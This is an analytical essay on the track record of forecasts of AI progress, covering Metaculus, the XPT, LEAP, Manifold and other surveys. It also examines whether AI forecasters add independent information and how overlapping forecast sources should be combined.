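In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they greatly underestimated progress, and that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Experts apparently underestimated it even more.

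Metaculus has a more mixed record. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The analysis used the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records than the community prediction does.

Each forecast was a distribution over possible values, so the analysis checked where in that distribution the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the true value should fall in each tenth of the distribution about equally often. Across all 69 questions, the analysis found no evidence of a departure from this pattern, but the overall result hid errors in opposite directions. Metaculus underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.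 It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

Some of the questions where forecasts were too high had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included forecasts of the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. The errors on benchmark questions are therefore better evidence of whether Metaculus users expected AI itself to improve too slowly.

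Questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and forecasts on those with more were not visibly more accurate. We would expect this if forecasters' errors correlate, because the effective number of forecasters is then close to its ceiling well before 100 people have answered. But it isn't strong evidence, since popular questions may also have been harder. The analysis covered only Metaculus, although the same questions ran on another platform, Hypermind, and the two crowds' errors could have been compared directly.

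Other analyses of Metaculus's AI questions don't show that forecasters consistently underestimate progress. According to Open Philanthropy, one from July 2021 covered 64 resolved questions and found weak signs that users had overestimated progress. An earlier, smaller tournament of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias on 34 questions.

In 2023, Metaculus examined all its resolved AI questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On 88 numerical questions, the community's average error was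 0.096 on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. So the users knew something about AI, but these scores don't show which way they tended to be wrong.

### The XPT's resolved questions

The XPT allows a closer comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months of 2022. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, released accuracy results for 38 of the 172 questions and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 were about how AI systems performed on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

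| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four outcomes, and superforecasters did so by more. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If one breakthrough could produce all of them, the chance of all four would be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The real figure is somewhere in between, so this is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence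 than four unrelated surprises would be.

The XPT and Steinhardt's 2021 contest both used MATH and MMLU, so their misses overlap too. Listing them as two separate failures counts some of the same progress twice.

The two groups also erred in the same direction on climate technology, but there they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

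Superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both AI and these two climate questions, and were therefore less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. This looks more like a general habit of expecting less change than a blind spot about AI. The habit improves their forecasts when a technology falls short of expectations, but makes them worse when it advances quickly.

Averaging the two groups' hydrogen forecasts gives $4.00, which is further from the actual figure than the superforecasters' forecast alone. Combining sources helps most when the truth lies between them, but on these AI and climate questions it lay outside the range of the two groups' forecasts.

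Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which means many personal errors canceled out. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

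The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about the risk of human extinction. The XPT's short-term results are some evidence of how well forecasters predict AI benchmarks, but they give little reason to prefer one group's view of AI catastrophe to the other's.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect fast progress have a different record. For its review of a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at how 421 people had forecast 2025. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for benchmark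 scores were fairly good:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |

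Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so forecasters don't always underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. But these forecasters were looking only a year ahead and had already seen several years of surprisingly fast progress.

The survey's respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had shown everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Here too, the question itself could have given everyone the same error, but that doesn't explain the whole miss, because even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem,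 but only about 0.6% did.

They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did so. Many doubted that AI could give much help to people with little training. Epoch AI points out that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another study. This may be the most interesting shared error in the review, because the people who made it had very different expectations about AGI. However, counting it as an error depends partly on OpenAI's judgement of its own models.

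The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions didn't settle who was right about the long term. Ajeya Cotra, one of the people whose AGI dates others most often rely on, came third, and the Metaculus Pro Forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. These are good results, but they come from a single survey that didn't test anyone's AGI date.

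LEAP also asked about FrontierMath. In its first round, in mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected a top score of 31% by the end of the year. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the median member of the public expected 27%. All of LEAP's groups were too low, but not wildly so. The result was just inside the top of the range of 23% to 41% that the median expert had given as the middle half of the possibilities. If both surveys measured the same score, the AI Digest's respondents did better several months earlier, with a forecast of 40%. They had seen OpenAI's claimed score of 24%, while LEAP's panelists had seen Epoch AI's own measurement of 19%, which may explain some of the gap.

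Scores on a coding benchmark overtook LEAP's forecasts by more. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved only one each, though together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still much too low, but with so few problems, the five-year error may be smaller than it looks.

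### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, that September.

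LEAP had asked about this roughly a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for all three dates. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%.

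Whether all three groups were badly wrong depends on when the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay institute considers a problem solved only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. For the one problem solved before AI, the wait was about seven years. If LEAP applies this rule, its 2030 question could resolve either way, but its 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", and the median expert's 10% will have been slightly too high.

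Some panelists gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and others because they thought AI couldn't do the mathematics. One mathematician wrote that current AI could get new results only by applying known techniques, and that top mathematicians would find these results very easy. The proofs contradict the mathematician's forecast but not the forecasts that relied on the rule. LEAP's organisers have every panelist's written reasons and could separate the two groups.

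The panelists also relied on different public statements. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. One panelist with a low forecast instead cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, largely because of Hassabis, and was surprised that others hadn't given his statement more weight.

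The crowd platforms had different questions again. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, only 17 people had forecast on it, and the median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, the Riemann proof may not count even after a journal publishes it.

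In July 2025, two Manifold markets whose titles differed only in two capital letters gave different chances that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem from 2025 to 2029. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31%, and *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55%. Each had about 50 traders. A third market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, stood at 24% in April 2025, but the deadline in its title was the end of 2028 and it closed a year earlier, at the end of 2027.

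| Forecasters | When | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by end of 2027, 20% by end of 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | August–September 2025 | 20.5% by end of 2030 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030 |
| Manifold, first market | July 2025 | 31% by end of 2029 |
| Manifold, second market | July 2025 | 55% by end of 2029 |
| Manifold, third market | April 2025 | 24% by end of 2027 or 2028 |

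Most of these forecasters probably didn't expect a correct proof by the end of 2026, although none of the questions covered exactly that. Two nearly identical Manifold markets differed by 24 points, more than LEAP's experts differed from the Metaculus crowd. With so few traders, Manifold's forecast depends a lot on which market someone checks.

Even if every forecast had clearly been wrong, one shared surprise would be weak evidence of a shared bias. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and when one does, everyone who gave it 20% is surprised together. Suppose we think there is a 25% chance that a panel is biased, so that events it rates at 20% really happen 40% of the time. If one such event happened, the odds of bias would double, raising the probability from 25% to 40%. If six out of ten unrelated such events happened, the odds would rise about twentyfold from their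 starting value, and the probability of bias would be 87%.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a hand-picked example. People are looking up these forecasts because AI proved it, and few will look up forecasts for the many things AI hasn't done. A fair test would choose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The earlier benchmark misses make bias in the forecasts more plausible, but the same rapid progress in AI reasoning may have caused several of them.

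### Metaculus and Manifold on the same questions

Different wording matters less for the 64 questions that MetaculusBot copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the periods when both platforms had forecasts, Metaculus was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 compared with Manifold's 0.107. If the questions are treated as independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but many were about the war in Ukraine and could have depended on the same events. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions, and the person who did the comparison worked at Metaculus.

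These scores show which platform was more accurate, but not how similar their errors were. We can still work out when it would have helped to combine them. For two forecasts $p$ and $q$, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{p+q}{2} - o\right)^2 = \frac{(p-o)^2 + (q-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{4}.$$

The first part averages 0.0955 over these questions. For the combination to beat Metaculus's 0.084, the average of $(p-q)^2$ would have to exceed 0.046, which means a typical gap of at least 21 percentage points between the platforms. Their forecasts usually followed similar paths, so a simple average probably wouldn't have beaten Metaculus alone. A small weight on Manifold might still have helped.

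Few of the 64 questions seem to have been about AI progress, so the result may not carry over to questions about AGI. Manifold has also changed since then, and its AI markets may attract more traders who know the subject.

### Why experts and superforecasters now agree

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after months of trying to persuade each other. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. In LEAP, the two groups give similar answers to most questions. They agree on the Millennium Prize question and are close on the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, with medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

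LEAP's groups may agree more than the XPT's did because LEAP asks about less extreme outcomes. Agreement about an event that kills 50 people doesn't show that the groups now agree about human extinction. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the XPT groups also disagreed about ordinary benchmarks, while LEAP's groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath.

The experts are also different people, and many of those in the XPT had worked on existential risk. Choosing different participants can make a disagreement much larger. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned experts put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

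A change of participants is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters, since both projects recruited them from the same small pool. They seem to have changed their minds. After the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In LEAP's 2026 round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2047. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large increase.

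Superforecasters also changed their answers within LEAP. In 2025, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest description of AI's impact. In 2026, the same people most often chose "technology of the century". The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Each group may have been influenced by new AI systems and by the other group's published forecasts.

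Superforecasters give higher forecasts than experts on some questions and lower ones on others, which suggests that the groups still use some judgement of their own. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts expected 25%.

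Similar medians can also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. On LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The median superforecaster may match the median expert because both groups contain a similar mix of optimists and sceptics. That mix could change quickly if one camp turns out to be right.

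## Do AI forecasters supply an independent view?

On short-term questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people, but their forecasts may not be independent of human ones or of each other. Most AI forecasters run on one of a few language models, which learned from text that people wrote, and they search the same web that human forecasters use. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts may agree partly because they draw on the same sources.

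### How accurate AI forecasters are

Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, which compares bots with ten of its paid Pro Forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros' combined forecast beat that of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), and was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The top four individual forecasters were still all Pros.

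The top AI systems are about level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and newer ones. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

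In May 2026, off-the-shelf models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus community prediction, and specialised systems were already more accurate than those models. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies involved, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thought that specialised systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

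### Crowd forecasts as inputs

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these, the prompt includes the platform's forecast from ten days before the answer is due. Entrants to the main leaderboard may also give their systems tools that could look up a newer forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that several models copy the forecast they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the platform forecasts in its prompts, and 26 of 122 were identical.

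The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own selection of models twice on the same questions, once with the platform's forecast and once without. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, compared the results on the benchmark's index,

$$\text{index} = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{B}),$$

where $B$ is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The median run scored 68.1 with the platform's forecast and only 51.5 without it. Submitting the platform's forecast unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models usually made it worse.

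This probably overstates how much the best systems would lose, because the institute's own models lack those systems' search tools and other software. AI systems can also evidently forecast some things without a crowd's help. The other half of ForecastBench's questions, on topics such as economic statistics, have no crowd forecast to copy, and 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on those questions in preliminary results in July 2026.

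The superforecasters saw the platforms' forecasts too. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". If an AI system also answers 36%, it may agree with the superforecaster only because both started from the same number.

Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots in FutureEval and forbids human involvement in a bot's forecasts in its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. The bots therefore can't copy the people they compete with, but they may find other people's forecasts. The winning bot in spring 2026 used several web search tools, and one question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A search on that could easily return a Polymarket price or an article quoting one. In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people answer the same questions, so a bot can presumably use the community prediction once it appears. It is unknown how much accuracy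 the best bots would lose without access to other people's forecasts.

Blocking an AI forecaster's searches wouldn't remove what it learned in training. Its training text probably included articles about Metaculus's AGI date, the surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's model. When someone asks it for a date, it may combine these forecasts without mentioning any of them, like the student in Barnett's example who writes down her friends' most common answer.

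### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different AI models make independent forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, using each question's title and background but no web search. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide as much information as 1.18 independent ones. Since the models could have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right, and the average correlation hardly changed.

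The trouble with the 0.77 is that each error includes the outcome, which makes even unrelated forecasts seem to share mistakes. Suppose that half of the events happen. Two models give an average of 70% to the events that happen and 40% to those that don't, and within each group their probabilities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each model's average error is −0.3 for events that happen and 0.4 for those that don't, a difference of 0.7. The correlation between their errors is then

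$$\frac{0.7^2 \times 0.25}{0.7^2 \times 0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.75.$$

Each model would have a Brier score of 0.165, close to the 0.16 to 0.18 that Spiro measured. Two models that share no mistakes could therefore have a correlation almost as high as the 0.77. But if they gave averages of 75% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would have almost the same Brier score and a correlation of only 0.46. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because Spiro's figures don't separate the events that happened from those that didn't.

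The models are also old. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones on 113 questions from Metaculus's 2025 bot contest. The researchers measured how far apart the models' probabilities were, without using the outcomes. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts much like Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more.

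The researchers also looked for the most accurate combination of five forecasts, and the best they found had two from their own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. The researchers chose the combination and scored it on the same questions, so some of Grok 4's advantage may be luck.

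Shared instructions can also give bots a common error. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 contest, using a common prompt that told them good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This could lead all of them to expect little change, a habit that seems to have made the XPT's superforecasters underestimate AI. Giving bots different information may help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, describes research in which AI agents were less likely to herd when each received different evidence.

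### Whether models have changed people's forecasts

People who ask the same model for advice may pick up the same mistakes, but the advice can also make their forecasts more accurate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Those who could consult one of two assistants based on an advanced model were 24–28% more accurate than a group with a weaker model. This was true even though one of the two assistants was deliberately overconfident and ignored how often similar events happen. There seem to be no good figures on how many Metaculus users or LEAP panelists consult models.

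In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced Metaculus. The study used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community prediction before that November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it would also have moved towards the truth as news came in, and the models' forecasts often pointed the same way. To separate the two, Spiro fitted

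$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1(o - p) + \beta_2(m - p) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the community prediction, $p$ is its earlier value, $o$ is the outcome, $m$ is the models' forecast and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained part. The estimate of $\beta_2$, the models' own pull, was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 20 points above the community, this would mean a move of about half a point towards them, though the data also fit a move of 1.5 points towards them or half a point away.

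The pull was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size it observed. Spiro estimates that a good test would need around 500 questions.

Even with more questions, the timing would make this result weak evidence of how much forecasters rely on models now. The second community prediction came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have been using it routinely to forecast. The models' forecasts also date from 2025 and may differ greatly from those ChatGPT would have given in early 2023.

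In the third study, Spiro tested whether people and models overestimate the chances of the same kinds of events. Spiro compared their average errors in five categories, such as health and geopolitics. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training text, and that Metaculus users may since have started correcting for the models' mistakes.

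The first part is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions and the later one had eight, and a change this large could easily be chance (p = 0.92). If unusually few of the 16 events happened, both people and models would seem to have overestimated technology, even if they had nothing in common. Spiro also reports only one set of model errors for both periods. More than three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier period, so we would expect a closer match there anyway.

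### Whether models improve a human forecast

A more direct test is to combine a model's forecast with a crowd's and see whether the result beats the crowd alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than the market alone, so the system seems to have added information missing from the market price. Because the questions were about past events, searches that accidentally returned later articles could also explain the gain. The researchers built a check for such leaks and found broadly similar accuracy on a modest number of live questions.

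*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), by researchers who also build forecasting systems, reports a much less favourable result for ordinary models. The researchers predicted outcomes from the platforms' forecasts alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the log-likelihood improved. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average gain was about 0.001, and newer models did no better. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, although that figure comes from only 23 people in a single round. Adding a superforecaster therefore raised the probability given to what happened by about 9% of its previous value ($e^{0.09} \approx 1.09$), compared with 0.1% for a model.

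Search may explain why the two results differ. Bridgewater's system repeatedly searches the news and checks disagreements between its own forecasts. Vaticinus Research also found somewhat larger gains from outside entries with research tools, though it considers that evidence fragile. A model that reasons from the same headlines as everyone else has very little private information, but a search could turn up a court filing that traders have missed.

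People don't always add much to a model's forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting contest about business ventures in which combining the best human with the best model did not improve on the model alone.

A less accurate forecast can still be more useful when combined with others. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's and models' forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Prompting for contrarian reasoning made the model's own forecasts less accurate, but its errors tended to go in the opposite direction from people's. Combining the two sets of forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, up from 3% with the ordinary prompt. Byun and Wilder also report a correlation of 0.96 between human and model errors on ForecastBench,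 but that figure deserves little weight. It has the same problem with shared outcomes as Spiro's, and the human forecasts have twice the squared error of always answering 50%, which suggests that something is wrong with the data.

None of these experiments tested forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A model's search is unlikely to find a decisive fact about that date, but it will easily find the forecasts from Metaculus and the AI researchers. If the model then gives a similar date, someone who already knows those forecasts learns almost nothing from it. The model could still be useful if it offers a new argument or finds an error in one of those forecasts, because people can check either one.

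Two AI systems may agree with each other for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten asked its two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, was briefly alarmed but did not give up on it, because AI forecasters have proved their skill on very different questions.

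## How should overlapping sources be combined and reported?

People tend to double-count shared information even when they have everything they need to correct for it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked volunteers, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. Half the volunteers saw all four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

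In one task, computers A, B, C and D estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0. People who received averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because B's, C's and D's estimates had each been averaged with A's. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and could do the same for C and D. Everyone therefore had the same information, and the best answer was the average of the original estimates, 7.75. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original estimates and 9.1 among people who saw the averages. Averaging the second group's numbers without correcting for A's repeated estimate gives 9.9.

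The answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, although everyone had first passed a quiz on how the computers produced the numbers. The mistake cost people about €2.70, nearly half of what a typical participant earned for accuracy. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the rewards, people spent longer on the tasks but did no better.

Enke and Zimmermann also measured how much each person neglected the overlap, on a scale from 0 (correcting for it fully) to 1 (simply averaging the numbers on the screen). The median was 0.68 for people who saw averages and 0.05 for people who saw the original estimates. Most people were close to either 0 or 1, so they tended to either notice the overlap or miss it completely.

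Someone at 1 gives computer A five-eighths of the total weight when it should get a quarter. This makes their typical error about a third larger, although their estimates are still right on average because A is unbiased. They also overreact whenever A's estimate is unusual. A reader who follows both Cotra and several people who rely on her model could overreact in the same way each time Cotra changes her date for advanced AI.

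The mistake is avoidable. Median neglect fell to zero when there were only two computers and one average. It rose to 0.25 when people saw more messages based on the same two computers, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When people worked with both the original estimates and the averages, most answered correctly. So a summary of AI forecasts may help readers by pointing out which ones share a source.

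Readers could also correct too much for overlap. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people give too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones.

### Several reports from one expert

In a test closer to reading the news, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019, *The Illusion of Consensus*) showed 240 Americans invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, and asked how much they agreed that it would, from 0 to 100. One group read four positive articles that cited four different experts, plus one negative article. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A control group read one positive and one negative article.

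Agreement was 15 points higher than in the control group among people who had read about four experts, and 13 points higher among people who had read about one expert four times. The two-point difference could easily be chance. People were good at recognising which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting doesn't explain why the difference was so small.

Participants might have assumed that each journalist had checked the expert's claim, in which case repetition would be some evidence for it. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check a claim about tax policy. The results were almost the same, with increases of 12 and 11 points. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles that shared one. Even among them, the increases of 20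 and 14 points were not significantly different. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest discount for shared sources.

People were much better at telling separate sources from one repeated source when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a school. Citing four witnesses increased agreement by 23 points, while citing one witness four times increased it by only 4 points. Four reports from one witness are obviously still one sighting. AGI forecasts are more like the articles about Japan's economy, because nobody can see when AGI will arrive.

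It is uncertain how common the mistake is. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which was made by students and failed. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts. Most found independent and shared sources about equally persuasive, but some found independent sources more persuasive.

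### How existing summaries treat overlap

Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, which uses forecasts from 2022 and 2023, is unusual in publishing numerical weights. Eight staff members rated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated about advanced AI, and the review averaged their ratings.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
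| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 40% |
| Combined | 1.00 | 57% |

To combine the forecasts, Epoch AI converted the probabilities to odds and took a weighted geometric mean,

$$O = O_1^{w_1} \times O_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times O_5^{w_5},$$

where $O_i$ is each forecast's odds and $w_i$ its weight.

The review describes no adjustment for overlap, and rating each forecaster's reliability doesn't correct for it. Samotsvety and Metaculus together have 63% of the weight, although the review mentions that Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for doing well on Metaculus. Cotra and Karnofsky, whose figures partly depend on Cotra's model, have another 29%. The survey of AI researchers has the remaining 8%. A reader of a forum copy, *literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, wished it were easier to tell how independent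 the approaches were, and assumed that Metaculus's forecast already took the others into account.

Correcting for the overlap would have made little difference to the combined forecast. If we give the five forecasts equal weight, the chance by 2050 falls from 57% to 53%. If we instead pair Samotsvety with Metaculus and Cotra with Karnofsky, and give each pair and the survey a third of the weight, it falls to 51%. The overlap matters more for how much confidence to place in the result.

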